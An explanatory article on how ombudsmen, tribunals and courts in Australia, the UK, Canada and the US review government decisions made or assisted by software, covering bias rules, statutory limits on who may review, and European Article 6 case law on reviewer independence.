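# Independent human review of algorithmic decisions by government: what ombudsmen, tribunals and courts require

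## How is a decision made with an algorithm reviewed, and what does independence mean?

Government agencies use software when they decide who receives a benefit, a visa, a tax bill or a care package. People can usually ask for a review, or second look, when a decision goes against them. The reviewer may be a colleague of the official who decided, an ombudsman (an independent officer who investigates complaints about public bodies), a tribunal or a court. "Independent human review" is a common name for the protection they should have, but the term means little without knowing what the software did, who the reviewer is, and what that reviewer is independent of.

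### What the software does

Software can make a decision, recommend one to an official, or sort cases before an official sees them.

Australia's unemployment payments are an example of software making decisions. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF), recipients must do things such as attend appointments and apply for jobs. Until 2022 the law required an official to reduce or cancel the payment of anyone who persistently failed to do these things without a reasonable excuse. In April 2022 Parliament changed "must" to "may", so someone now had to consider whether cancellation suited the person's circumstances, but nobody changed the computer system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that officials still decided only whether the person had a reasonable excuse. Once an official recorded that there was none, the system cancelled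 the payment automatically. This happened to 964 people before the department paused such cancellations in July 2024. Although an official took part in every case, nobody decided whether to cancel, so these were automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person that software produces without meaningful human involvement.

The UK Home Office has a tool called IPIC that applies business rules to immigration records and returns a prioritised list of recommended next actions. Privacy International, a campaign group that has examined the training materials, says these recommendations cover deportations and the conditions of immigration bail. The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's information regulator, that a member of staff accepts or rejects each recommendation and that there are no targets for either. The result is an algorithm-assisted decision, which an official makes after software has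 scored, sorted, summarised or recommended.

Since 2018, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada has used software models to sort visitor-visa applications into groups for officers. The models first handled applications from China and India, and since January 2022 they have handled those from all other countries too. No tool can refuse an application or recommend refusal, according to the department's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister. But the same models also approve the eligibility part of some straightforward applications, so they both sort applications and make some decisions, though only in the applicant's favour.

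How a tool is classified can affect whether it must be assessed and when people can challenge its output. Canadian departments must complete an impact assessment for tools that make or recommend decisions, but not for tools that only assign files to officers, according to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*. In Australia, courts applying the main judicial review statute generally treat only something final or operative as a "decision", not an intermediate conclusion. A person whom software has sorted into a slower queue may therefore have to wait for a refusal and challenge that. They may also never learn about the sorting. In *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, applicants told New Canadian Media that they often could not tell whether sorting had affected their case.

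The line between recommending and deciding is not very firm. In *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), the Australian Attorney-General's Department lists several ordinary ways a computer can assist an official. In one of them, the computer recommends a decision and the official signs it off without doing any analysis of their own. Formally, the official has made that decision, but the department accepts that some automated steps affect the outcome so much that they may need the same safeguards as full automation.

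### The ladder of review

*AI for Administrative Justice* (Nuffield Foundation, 2024) lists four ways of seeking redress against officials: internal review, ombudsmen, tribunal appeals and judicial review. Internal review, tribunal appeals and judicial review can be seen as steps increasingly removed from the agency, although people do not always take them in order, and the ombudsman is more of a separate route.

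In an internal review, the agency reviews its own decision. For many British benefits this is called mandatory reconsideration, and the claimant normally has a month to ask for it. A different decision-maker reviews the case, as the charity Turn2us explains in *Challenging Department for Work and Pensions benefit decisions*. The reviewer looks at the whole claim to decide what the right decision is. The government's guide *Challenge a benefit decision (mandatory reconsideration)* warns that the benefit may therefore stop, fall, rise or stay the same. The outcome is the agency's own new decision, so it binds the agency from the start.

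An ombudsman works outside the agency and asks whether it behaved properly. The usual charge is maladministration, which covers faults such as delay, bias or failure to consider evidence. In the job seekers' case, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees Australia's federal agencies, gave the opinion that two agencies had acted contrary to law. The opinion did not restore anyone's payment, but it came with seven recommendations, the first of which was that the agencies not resume cancellations until they had fixed the system. The agencies accepted the recommendations, according to the press release *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025), though they were not legally required to.

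A tribunal, whose members are outside the agency, can decide the case again. This is called merits review. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal takes a fresh look at the facts, the law and the policy, and considers new information. Its predecessor, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, asked what the legally correct decision was or, where more than one would be correct, which was preferable. The current tribunal can affirm the decision, vary it, set it aside or send it back to the agency (remittal) under section 105 of the 2024 Act that created it, as the law firm Hall & Wilcox notes in *Decision-making powers in the Administrative Review Tribunal*. The result binds the agency. The tribunal can review a decision only where an Act or other instrument provides for it, and sometimes only after an internal review. British claimants follow a similar order, with reconsideration first and then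 an appeal to the independent First-tier Tribunal, as Disability Rights UK explains in *Appeals and mandatory reconsiderations*.

In a judicial review, a judge considers whether the agency acted lawfully. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review*, a guide for the public in England and Wales, says that the court will not substitute what it thinks is the correct decision, and that the public body may be able to make the same decision again if it acts lawfully. The court's order binds the agency but usually does not determine the final result.

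The case of any one of the 964 job seekers shows how merits review differs from judicial review. A tribunal reviewing the cancellation on its merits would ask whether the person had a reasonable excuse and, if not, whether cancelling the payment was the right response. If it decided that cancelling was not the right response, it could restore the payment. A court would ask whether anybody had exercised the choice that Parliament created in 2022. It would find that nobody had, and would normally set the cancellation aside and send the case back for a new decision. An official could then consider the person's circumstances and lawfully cancel the payment again.

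The tribunal, then, usually offers more to a single person, but it may offer very little to everyone else affected by the same software. The Australian scheme Robodebt raised welfare debts automatically, using average fortnightly income where it should have used what people earned in each fortnight. Tribunal rulings against this method each settled one person's debt but did not stop its use. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor then sitting on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled the method unlawful, as The Canberra Times later recounted. Numerous other tribunal decisions rejected averaging, yet the scheme ran until 2019, as Community Legal Centres Australia records in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

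Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that government gamed merits review to avoid accountability, that the ombudsman machinery failed to examine legality, and that only the courts ended the scheme, on a point of law. By then it had raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. Carney took part in these events, but the debt figures come from the royal commission that investigated the scheme. Services Australia, in its *Statement of Commitment learning from merits review*, now promises a legal review of every decision the tribunal changes. If the agency keeps that promise, one claimant's win could benefit other claimants.

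Carney writes that Australia relies most heavily on merits review, while the United States, for example, offers protection earlier, through open hearings before an agency makes a new rule. In Carney's view, neither approach has a good record against automated welfare systems, and neither do the courts.

### Four meanings of independence

A reviewer can be independent of the agency, of the person who made the decision, or of the algorithm's output. People also use "independent review" to mean that the reviewer has the power to reach a different result, though that is not strictly independence.

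Independence from the agency depends on who appoints and employs the reviewer. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had it because the Governor-General appointed them and they did not answer to any department whose decisions they reviewed. An internal reviewer by definition lacks it, but can still be independent of the original decision-maker if they are new to the case. Whether a review breaches the common-law rule against bias often depends on this second kind of independence.

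Independence from the output is harder to observe because it concerns how the reviewer thinks. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. IPIC shows how a tool's design can encourage it. Privacy International found that officials must give an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept one. They have full power to disagree, but doing so takes more effort. That does not prove that they agree too often, but it is an odd arrangement for a department that relies on their judgement as the safeguard. Canada's immigration department, by contrast, has a tool that looks for patterns of fraud but does not share its outputs directly with the officers who decide individual applications. This is meant to prevent officers from refusing an application simply because software flagged it.

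*Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in The UK Administrative Justice* (Alshehri, 2026) identifies a lack of transparency, gaps in regulation and a lack of expertise as obstacles facing British review bodies. A reviewer who cannot find out how an algorithm produced a score, or could not understand the explanation, has little basis for questioning the score.

A reviewer can be independent in one respect but not in another, as an invented case shows. A council uses software to score how much home care an elderly man needs. The software gives ten hours a week, an official adopts the figure, and the man asks for a review. A second official, who is new to the file, sees the ten-hour figure, checks that the first official entered the answers correctly, and confirms the decision. She is independent of her colleague, but not of the council and hardly of the score.

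Now suppose she assesses the man herself before looking at the score, and arrives at fourteen hours. She still works for the council, but she has made her judgement independently of the software. If the rules let her award fourteen hours, the man gets what he wanted without going to a tribunal. But her assessment can't help him if the rules fix his care at whatever the software produces. Australian aged-care assessors were in much the same position when they could not override their classification tool, as iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

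A tribunal would be independent of the council and could award fourteen hours. But if the council gives the tribunal the score without explaining how the software produced it, and the man has no assessment of his own, the tribunal may settle on ten because it has no better evidence. A judge would also be independent of the council, the official and the software, but ordinarily could not award fourteen hours.

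Which of these failings matters depends on the complaint. If the man thinks the first official was prejudiced against him, a review by a different official may be enough. But if he thinks the software undercounts people with his condition, even a fair-minded new official will not help him if she trusts the software.

### Where the requirements come from

No single legal code specifies which of these qualities an agency's review must have. In Britain, the Home Office used a triage tool to pick out possible sham marriages for investigation, and the Public Law Project, a legal charity, launched a challenge based on four bodies of rules. It alleged that the tool's outputs appeared to discriminate indirectly by nationality, that the Home Office had apparently not met its statutory equality duty, and that secrecy about the tool breached data protection law. It also alleged that, if officials did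 not manually review every "fail", the Home Office was breaching its own published policy and a section of the Immigration Act 2014.

The common law, the rules judges have built up case by case, underlies all of them and requires public bodies to act fairly and rationally, even when they use software. The Attorney-General's Department states that administrative law applies whether a person or a computer makes the decision, and that a decision that breaches it may be invalid.

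Human rights law gives people more grounds to challenge automated systems in some countries than in others. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud as incompatible with human rights. People fighting Australia's Robodebt scheme could not make that argument, because the country has no federal human rights charter and no regional equivalent of the European Convention on Human Rights, as Ng, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era*.

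Data protection law is uneven too. In the European Union and the UK, it includes a right to human intervention in certain automated decisions. From 10 December 2026, Australian law requires organisations to include information about automated decision-making in their privacy policies, according to the *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) from the OAIC, the country's information regulator. This requirement helps people find out about the software but does not give them a right to a review.

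Other statutes govern particular programmes, such as Canada's immigration Act, which allows automated systems to make decisions. In Australia, the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions. The social security one dates from 2001. Some only grant the authority, while others add safeguards.

All of this is binding law, unlike guidance. Daly's *Accountable Automated Decision-making* nonetheless counts soft law and policy, alongside legislation and judicial review, among the ways of holding agencies to account. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions warns agencies against systems that constrain an official's discretion. No court would enforce the guide as such, but the Ombudsman used it as a standard when criticising the automatic cancellations.

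The Robodebt royal commission recommended in 2023 that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with a clear path to review. In 2026 the Attorney-General was still leading work on one, iTnews reported. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, has introduced a private member's bill to implement the commission's recommendations on automation, according to *No more Robodebt* in The Medical Republic. The bill would set one standard across government, including human override for high-risk decisions and a right to review.

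For now, these questions arise separately for each Act. A system that makes decisions under legislation needs express authority in that legislation, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), its advice for officials who commission new laws. The Office also tells those officials to consider what happens when a person replaces the computer's decision, and whether the new decision is open to merits review.

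## Must the reviewer be someone who took no part in the original decision?

An official who has refused a claim is badly placed to review the refusal. The common law deals with this through a general rule against bias, and many statutes also specify who may carry out a particular kind of review. These rules assume that a person made the original decision, so they are hard to apply when software made most of it.

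### What a fair-minded observer would think

A complaint of bias can succeed without proof that the official was actually biased. In England, the test from the House of Lords in *Porter v Magill* (2001) is whether a fair-minded and informed observer would conclude that there was a real possibility of bias. The Australian High Court's test in *Ebner v Official Trustee in Bankruptcy* (2000) is slightly more generous to the complainant, and asks whether the observer might reasonably apprehend that the decision-maker might not bring an impartial mind to the question. Canadian courts require more. The test in the Federal Court's *Fournier v. Attorney General of Canada* (2024) is whether a reasonable and informed person, having thought the matter through, would conclude that the decision-maker would more likely than not fail to decide fairly.

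It can be hard to show that a reviewer had already made up their mind. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects tax and also ran several pandemic benefits, had found Marie-Isabelle Fournier ineligible for money it had already paid her. An officer who reviewed her case refused her on the original ground and a new one. The officer's notes recorded that the review was continuing, but ended with an entry for a denial letter, date "to be determined". Fournier argued that the officer had already made up their mind. The judge disagreed, saying that the threshold for bias is high, that the officer was near the end of the process, and that a fresh decision may rest on fresh grounds. Fournier still won, because the government conceded that the officer had not explained the refusal properly or let her send in further evidence.

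Earlier involvement in a case is usually better evidence of bias than a careless note. In *Isbester v Knox City Council* (2015), an Australian council officer helped prosecute a woman over an attack by her dog, then sat on the panel that considered whether to destroy the dog. Another panel member formally made the decision, but the High Court still held it invalid because an observer might reasonably think that someone who had acted as a prosecutor would want to see the matter through.

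### Goldberg v. Kelly

The leading American case, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), concerned New York City welfare recipients whose payments the city could stop without first giving them a hearing in person. The Supreme Court held that due process entitled them to a hearing, with an impartial decision-maker, before the payments stopped. The Court said that prior involvement in some aspects of a case would not necessarily disqualify a welfare official, but that the official should not have taken part in making the determination under review. This would rule out a supervisor who had approved ending a recipient's payments, but not necessarily an official who had once helped her with a rent problem.

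This rule is fairly tolerant, and it probably has to be. In a small welfare office, most of the staff may have dealt with a family at some point, and barring all of them could leave nobody to hold the hearing.

*Goldberg* still sets the minimum standard for hearings in some modern programmes. A federal regulation, which the legal database Casemine reproduces, requires states to meet that standard in hearings for Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes.

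### How the statutes word it

Statutes and regulations draw the line in different places, and small differences in wording can change who may act as reviewer.

| Review | Who may not conduct it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid hearing, US | Anyone "directly involved in the initial determination" | Federal regulation |
| Welfare hearing, New York | Anyone "involved in any way with the action in question" | State regulation |
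| Social Security disability hearing, US | Anyone "involved in making the determination you are appealing" | Federal regulation |
| Tax collection hearing, US | Anyone with "prior involvement with respect to the unpaid tax" | Statute |
| Homelessness review, England | Any officer involved in the original decision, or not senior to the officer who made it | Regulations |
| Pandemic benefit second review, Canada | Anyone "involved in the first review and decision" | Agency practice |

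Suppose a clerk copies a claimant's income into a computer system, the system calculates that it is over the limit, and an official signs the refusal. Under the Medicaid rule in the eCFR, an online edition of US federal regulations, the agency could argue that the clerk was not *directly* involved and so may review the case. That argument would fail under the New York wording in WNYLC's *358-5.6 Hearing officer*, because the clerk was involved in some way. Under the disability rule, quoted in J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *Disability hearing* (2023), the answer depends on whether entering the figure was part of *making* the determination.

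A state may hold a local Medicaid hearing with a right of appeal to the state agency. Anyone who took part in the local decision may not take part in the decision on appeal.

The tax rule, section 6330(b)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code, applies when the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) proposes to seize property for unpaid tax and the taxpayer asks for a hearing. It disqualifies an officer who has dealt with that unpaid tax in another role, even if they had no part in the proposed seizure. But Treasury regulations confine the rule to the same taxpayer, tax and period, so an officer who handled last year's bill may hear a dispute about this year's. The taxpayer may also waive the requirement.

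England's homelessness rule is the only one in the table that mentions rank. An officer who reviews a colleague's decision that the council does not have to house someone must have taken no part in the decision and must be senior to that colleague. A junior officer who had nothing to do with the case might still be reluctant to overrule the boss.

### Taking part when software decides

All these rules exclude people because of something they did. When a computer system cancelled Australian job seekers' payments, the official who had recorded that a job seeker had no reasonable excuse had not made the decision to cancel. But it would be odd to let that official review the cancellation, because the reviewer would have to reconsider the finding about the excuse. The sensible reading is that an official who supplies a finding on which the outcome depends has taken part in the decision, even if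 software produces the outcome.

A rule that the reviewer must have taken no part in the original decision excludes nobody if no official took part in it, so any member of staff can act as reviewer. The parties may even dispute whether there was a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax official used a computer template to produce a letter that appeared to accept a reduced payment. Two of the three judges held that the tax office had not made a decision, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one.

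It is less clear whether someone involved earlier, such as an analyst who chose the threshold at which the software refuses a claim, may review a refusal. The analyst may have influenced the outcome more than anyone who handled the file. But courts do not usually treat a general view about policy as bias in an individual case. In *FTC v. Cement Institute* (1948), the US Supreme Court let members of the Federal Trade Commission hear a case about a pricing system that they had already told Congress they thought was unlawful. By that reasoning, the analyst could probably review individual refusals, although a claimant could cite New York's "in any way" wording to argue otherwise.

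Under section 6751(b) of the US Internal Revenue Code, which Congress passed in 1998, the IRS cannot impose most penalties unless the immediate supervisor of the person who first determined the penalty approves it in writing. Congress exempted penalties "automatically calculated through electronic means", so automation can remove this human check altogether.

In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), an IRS computer program examined a married couple's return, proposed a penalty for substantially understating their tax and, when they did not respond, generated the formal notice. No human examiner took part. The Tax Court held that the exception applied, so nobody had to approve the penalty. The wording hardly allowed any other result, because a program is not an "individual" and has no supervisor.

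One argument for the exception is that Congress was worried about examiners threatening penalties as bargaining chips, which a computer program does not do. But a supervisor can also notice mistakes, or ask whether the taxpayer had a good reason for the error, which is a defence to this kind of penalty. Under Treasury regulations issued in 2024, the exception no longer applies if the taxpayer challenges the proposed penalty and an IRS employee considers the challenge before the penalty is imposed. Taxpayers who respond to the IRS's letter can therefore get a human check, but those who are ill, have moved house or do not understand the letter may never get one.

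### Canada's second reviewers

Canada paid its pandemic benefits quickly, largely trusting applicants' word that they qualified, and checked many of the claims afterwards. A Canada Revenue Agency officer carried out the first review. Applicants found ineligible had 30 days to ask for a second review by a different officer. After that, they could only go to court. When Heather Sinclair asked for a third review, the judge in the Federal Court case *Sinclair v. Canada Revenue Agency* (2026) told her there was "no such thing". The scheme has since closed, according to the agency's *Validating your application*.

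The CRA separated the two officers as a matter of practice. The Acts that created the two main benefits did not prescribe an internal review procedure, and the CRA adopted the two steps itself, as the judge noted in the Federal Court's *Robson v. Attorney General of Canada* (2026). The agency promised a different officer in its decision letters, one of which appears in the Federal Court's *Mentis v. Canada Revenue Agency* (2025). It made the same promise for a dental benefit, "to maintain impartiality and transparency", in its *If you disagree with the decision*. Parliament created a right to a review for one later benefit in the Government of Canada's *Canada Worker Lockdown Benefit Act* (2021). The minister must review a decision on request and then confirm, vary or rescind it, but the section does not specify who must carry out the review.

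The practice of assigning a new officer to a review can still acquire legal force. The judge in *Robson* accepted that a clear and unambiguous statement by an agency can create a legitimate expectation about procedure, though not about the result. A written promise that a new officer will conduct the review seems to be such a statement. The common-law rule against bias also applies, whether or not an Act mentions reviewers.

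Hatim Badrana relied on that rule. He took the CRA to court over his second refusal and settled when it agreed that an officer with no previous involvement would review his case. A new officer did so, and refused him ten days after he dropped the court action. But the manager who signed the refusal letter had also signed the previous one. In the Federal Court's *Badrana v. Attorney General of Canada* (2024), the government conceded that the two signatures created an appearance of bias, and the judge sent the case back again. Because of the concession, the court did not have to rule on whether signing an earlier decision always disqualifies a manager from signing the next one. Still, the government's lawyers evidently thought that a manager who signs a decision has taken part in it.

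The second reviewers were new to the case but started with the existing file. Joseph Robson's reviewer read the earlier entries in the CRA's system. Another applicant's reviewer considered the first officer's notes, according to a summary in Canadian Lawyer. Many also made their own inquiries. In the Federal Court's *Haque v. Canada Revenue Agency* (2025), the second reviewer went through the documents from both reviews, spoke to the applicant by phone and gave him another 15 days to find proof of his income. Sinclair's reviewer tried to match her emails to clients with deposits in her bank account, and could verify only $413.09 of the $5,000 she needed to have earned.

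In another case, the Federal Court (2026) recorded that the second reviewer refused the applicant for the same reasons as the first. This does not show that the second reviewer copied anything, since the evidence may have been inadequate both times. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether the second reviewer considered the case carefully or just repeated the first decision. Judges treat the reviewers' notes as part of the reasons, so they have to look there for signs of independent work.

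Courts have good reason to check the second reviewer's independence, because a second review can excuse faults in the first. The CRA had misplaced Robson's original documents, and he complained that its staff had given him contradictory explanations. The judge held that the second review had remedied any earlier unfairness, since Robson had been able to resend everything and the new officer had considered it. That reasoning depends on how independent the second officer was of the first review.

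### Sending the case to someone else

The Canadian government conceded that its refusals of pandemic benefits to a Mr. Leibel were unreasonable and unfair, but the Federal Court still declined to decide whether he was eligible. It sent the case back (remittal) because that decision was the agency's job. When judges send a case back, they can exclude officers who worked on it before. They sent both Fournier's and Badrana's cases to officers with no previous involvement, for what would be the Canada Revenue Agency's fourth decision on each.

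English courts do not always require a new reviewer. In *Feld v Barnet London Borough Council* (2004), the Court of Appeal allowed an officer who had carried out a homelessness review to carry out another in the same case after the first review decision no longer stood. The regulations exclude those involved in the original decision, and the earlier review did not count as the original decision. The court also thought that a fair-minded observer would expect a trained reviewing officer to be able to look at the case again.

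Assigning a new officer may not help much, if a complaint from Canadian immigration lawyers is right. The Canadian Press (2026) reported that immigration cases in the Federal Court had risen from about 6,400 in 2020 to more than 28,000 in 2025, and that some lawyers partly blamed automation for a decline in the quality of decisions. One of them, Andrew Koltun, described an Afghan refugee whose application an officer had refused without looking at all the evidence. Koltun won a judicial review and the court sent the case back, but he said the second refusal "just copy-and-pasted the first reasons" and made the same error. The client had then waited more than a year and a half without getting a date for another hearing.

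The immigration department disputes that technology caused the increase, and cites the record number of applications it has processed. The minister's press secretary said that trained officers make all refusals after a full human review, and that AI plays no role in decisions on applications. The claim about AI is too broad, because the department uses models to automatically approve the eligibility of some visitors, but those models do not refuse anyone.

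Koltun's account does not establish that software caused the copying, since an official can copy a paragraph without AI. Nor does it establish that a different officer wrote the second refusal. If the same officer wrote both, we can learn little from the case about whether changing the reviewer works. If a new officer wrote the second, the change did not help the applicant. The account is only one lawyer's description of one case, but it identifies a real weakness in remittal, which is that even when a court orders a new officer to take over, that officer will still find the old reasons in the file.

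### A new officer with the same tool

In an agency that relies on software, the new officer may see the same score and use the same template as the first. Whether the new officer counts as separate depends on the purpose of the separation.

If the aim is to catch mistakes, there is a strong argument that the reviewer need not be new to the case. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 100 people, 50 because officials misread their documents and 50 because its software miscounts irregular earnings. New officers who catch four out of five misreadings but accept the software's figures will correct 40 of the misread cases and none of the miscounted ones. Adding a third or fourth officer would correct hardly any of the miscounted cases, because they would all rely on the same faulty figures.

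Notes can spread errors in a similar way. The Tax Ombudsman's *Bias isn't always seen* (2026) looked at four enforcement programmes in the Australian Taxation Office, where one team selects taxpayers and another checks them. It found that internal notes can make a taxpayer appear high risk even without evidence, and that case workers take the notes at face value. "Once you are marked in the system, there is no going back," one submission complained.

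This evidence is limited because the review concerned investigators and auditors, not officials who reconsider decisions, and was not about algorithms. It found no systemic failure and did not test how well the office's safeguards work in practice. It also describes a taxpayer who came under suspicion because of links to another person, but avoided any adverse finding by showing that the transfers between them were legitimate. So people can overcome a label, at least if they have the documents and get a chance to produce them.

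On the other hand, the law disqualifies people, and the observer in the bias test asks about the decision-maker's mind. An officer who has never seen a case has not prejudged it merely because a colleague used the same software. If sharing a tool were enough to disqualify a reviewer, the agency might have nobody left to carry out a review. Common tools and templates also help officials treat similar people alike. If each reviewer calculated income in their own way, their reviews would be independent but unfair. Shared notes also help the new officer see which documents the last one overlooked.

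The second argument is stronger in law. A new officer using the same tool will normally satisfy the rule against bias and most of the statutory wordings. But consistency is valuable only if the shared method is sound. Under Robodebt, for example, a new officer who trusted the income averaging would have confirmed the debt.

A claimant who thinks the tool is wrong therefore has little to gain from alleging that the reviewer was biased or asking for a different reviewer. It fits the problem better to argue that the reviewer ignored relevant evidence, or fettered their discretion (unlawfully gave it up) by letting the tool's output settle the case. Both arguments concern what the reviewer did with the file, so they are available even if the reviewer had never seen it before.

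## When must the reviewer sit outside the agency?

An officer newly assigned to a case may have an open mind but still works for the agency that must pay if the claimant wins. The common-law rule against bias usually allows this. European human rights law goes further and gives people access to a decision-maker outside the agency, although that decision-maker may become involved late and may have little power to re-examine the facts.

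### Article 6 and "full jurisdiction"

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the UK and 45 other countries, entitles people to a fair hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal" when a decision determines their "civil rights and obligations". The European Court of Human Rights interprets "civil rights" to cover most disputes about social security and welfare, including benefits that claimants never paid contributions towards.

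The Court judges a reviewer's independence by who appoints them and for how long, what protects them from outside pressure, and whether they appear independent. An official who reviews a colleague's decision will nearly always fail this test. An ombudsman is outside the agency but usually can only recommend a remedy, whereas an Article 6 tribunal must be able to decide the case.

An agency may still use its own staff as reviewers. If the person can then go to an independent court or tribunal with "full jurisdiction", the European Court of Human Rights considers the two stages together, and the second can make up for the first reviewer's lack of independence. Lawyers often call this the composite approach. Without it, every council would need a court-like body to hear complaints about parking permits and council flats.

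The second body has "full jurisdiction" if it has enough power for the kind of decision in dispute, even if it can't decide the whole case again. In England that body is often a court conducting a judicial review or hearing an appeal limited to points of law, which is much the same. The court can set a decision aside if there was no evidence for a finding, if the finding was plainly untenable, or if the official misunderstood or did not know an established and relevant fact. It can't make its own findings, and it must accept any tenable view the official took of who was telling the truth. Four British cases tested whether these powers are enough.

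### From Bryan to Ali

John Bryan, a farmer in Cheshire, put up two brick buildings without planning permission. He said they were agricultural buildings, which would not have needed it. The council thought they looked like houses and ordered him to demolish them. A government planning inspector agreed, noting the Georgian-style windows and a residential-looking porch.

In *Bryan v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights held that a planning inspector was not independent because the minister whose policies were at issue could take a case away from an inspector at any time, even though ministers rarely did so. It still found no breach of Article 6, because Bryan had been able to appeal to the High Court on points of law, his arguments there were mostly about planning policy, and the High Court had answered them one by one.

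Bryan disputed the inspector's finding about what the buildings were designed for, but dropped the point before the High Court hearing. His lawyers said the High Court had too little power over findings of fact for the argument to succeed. The Strasbourg judges treated the facts as undisputed, even though Bryan had apparently stopped disputing them because the appeal was so limited. They added that the High Court could at least have checked whether the finding was perverse or irrational, and that this limited review was acceptable in a specialised field such as planning.

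The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, extended this reasoning to welfare in *Runa Begum v Tower Hamlets* (2003). The council had offered Runa Begum, who was homeless, a flat. She refused it, saying that the estate was known for drugs and crime and was close to a friend of her former husband, and asked for a review. The reviewer, a manager at the same council, found that the estate had no serious problems and that the risk of meeting the former husband was tolerable.

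Everyone accepted that the manager was not an independent tribunal, but the Lords held unanimously that an appeal on points of law was enough. Lord Bingham gave three reasons, which the European Court of Human Rights' *Tsfayo v. the United Kingdom* (2006) sets out. First, the council was sharing scarce housing among many people in need. Second, the manager had to settle some disputed facts, but these were "only staging posts" towards wider judgements about local conditions and other available housing, which called for a housing officer's experience. Third, the review procedure had safeguards to keep the manager's mind open. Lord Hoffmann added that Parliament could reasonably limit how much of a welfare budget went on administration and legal disputes.

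Tiga Tsfayo's case involved none of the broad judgements that Lord Bingham had in mind. She had come to London from Ethiopia, spoke little English, and did not send in the annual form to renew her housing benefit. When she learned that the payments had stopped, she applied again and asked the council to backdate the new claim. It could do so only if she had "good cause" for claiming late. She said she had not known anything was wrong until her landlord wrote about rent arrears. By then she had lost £860 in housing benefit, and her landlord was trying to evict her.

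A review board of the council's own elected councillors heard her appeal. They decided she must have received some letter from the council about her council tax during those months, although nobody produced one, and refused to backdate the claim. The High Court dismissed her application for judicial review because the decision was not irrational and the Convention was not yet part of English law.

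The Strasbourg judges found a breach of Article 6. The councillors had decided "a simple question of fact", mainly by disbelieving her, and this required no special expertise and involved no wider policy. The board was also connected to the council, which was a party to the dispute. Central government normally refunded 95% of a council's spending on housing benefit, but only 50% where the council accepted good cause for a late claim, so the council would have had to pay half the money itself. The High Court could not rehear Tsfayo's evidence or form its own view of whether she was truthful, so no independent body could decide that question.

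She got €2,000 for non-financial harm caused by the way the board had decided her claim, but not the lost benefit, because the judges would not guess what a fair tribunal would have decided. The UK had already replaced the boards with independent tribunals in 2001. For ten years, the Council on Tribunals, an official advisory committee, had called for the boards' abolition in every annual report.

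Fazia Ali, a homeless mother of two in Birmingham, made the natural argument from *Tsfayo* that anyone whose case depended on a plain fact could insist on an independent finding of that fact. By law, her council could treat a refusal of a flat as ending its duty to house her only if it had offered the flat in writing. The council said it had sent her a written offer, but she said the letter never came. A council reviewing officer phoned her and understood her to admit that she had received it. Ali said she had thought they were talking about a different offer. The officer found against her, and the county court declined to hear evidence about the letter.

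Ali lost, even though the dispute was over a simple fact, whether a letter had arrived. The UK Supreme Court held in 2010 that Article 6 did not apply, because help with housing depends on a series of judgements by the council and is not a civil right. In *Fazia Ali v. the United Kingdom* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 6 did apply but unanimously found no breach.

The Strasbourg judges gave several reasons. Unlike the councillors in Tsfayo, the reviewing officer gave no cause to doubt her impartiality. She had to be senior to the first official and new to the case, consider what Ali told her, and give reasons. The letter also mattered little, since Ali had known about the offer, visited the flat and turned it down because of the building's condition. Finally, the scheme dealt with "a multitude of small cases" and was meant to help needy people in an economical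 way. The judges held that Article 6 does not require a court to hear the witnesses again when officials in such a scheme have already properly investigated the facts.

### Why plain facts are harder to review

The cases support the rule of thumb that the more a decision depends on a plain disputed fact, the less judicial review alone can make up for a reviewer who is not independent. *Ali* shows that the rule is not strict. The reviewer's ties to the agency, the quality of the internal procedure and the importance of the fact to the outcome also matter.

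Mr Justice Moses, an English judge, gave the best explanation of the rule in a 2001 case about another council's review board, in a passage the Strasbourg judges later relied on. When a reviewer with ties to one side decides whom to believe, those ties may affect the finding without leaving a trace in the written reasons. Clear reasons that fit the evidence therefore don't show that the finding was unaffected. A judge can often tell from the reasons that an official misapplied a policy, but not that the official would have believed the claimant if somebody else had been paying.

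Lord Hoffmann made a related distinction in a planning case, *Alconbury* (2001). He said that Parliament can lay down general rules for tax, but that applying them to a particular person is a job for independent tribunals. No general rule can settle in advance where a road should go, he said, so elected politicians may decide that themselves. Software is best suited to the first kind of decision, in which an agency applies a fixed rule to facts about a person. If Lord Hoffmann's distinction is right, the case for an independent hearing is strongest for many of the decisions that are easiest to automate.

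The main argument against the rule is that it is hard to apply. In *Ali*, Lord Justice Thomas pointed out in the Court of Appeal that even a finding that a flat is suitable rests on plain facts. If claimants could get a full rehearing of some facts but not others, they and their councils would first have to argue about which kind of fact was in dispute. That is a fair objection to splitting up a single housing decision, but it has less force against a scheme in which nearly every dispute is about a plain fact, such as how much someone earned.

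### A benefit stopped because of a data match

Suppose an agency's computer compares benefit records with bank data and finds an account in a claimant's name that holds more than the savings limit. The agency stops her benefit. She says the money is her mother's and that she looks after it because her mother is ill. An official new to the case reviews it, does not believe her, and confirms the decision.

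The benefit is a fixed sum of money under set rules, so Article 6 applies. The official works for the agency and is not an independent tribunal. The dispute is about whose money it is, and settling it takes no specialist knowledge and involves no policy. The answer decides the whole case, unlike the question about the letter in Ali. On each of these points the claimant's case is closer to Tsfayo than to Runa Begum.

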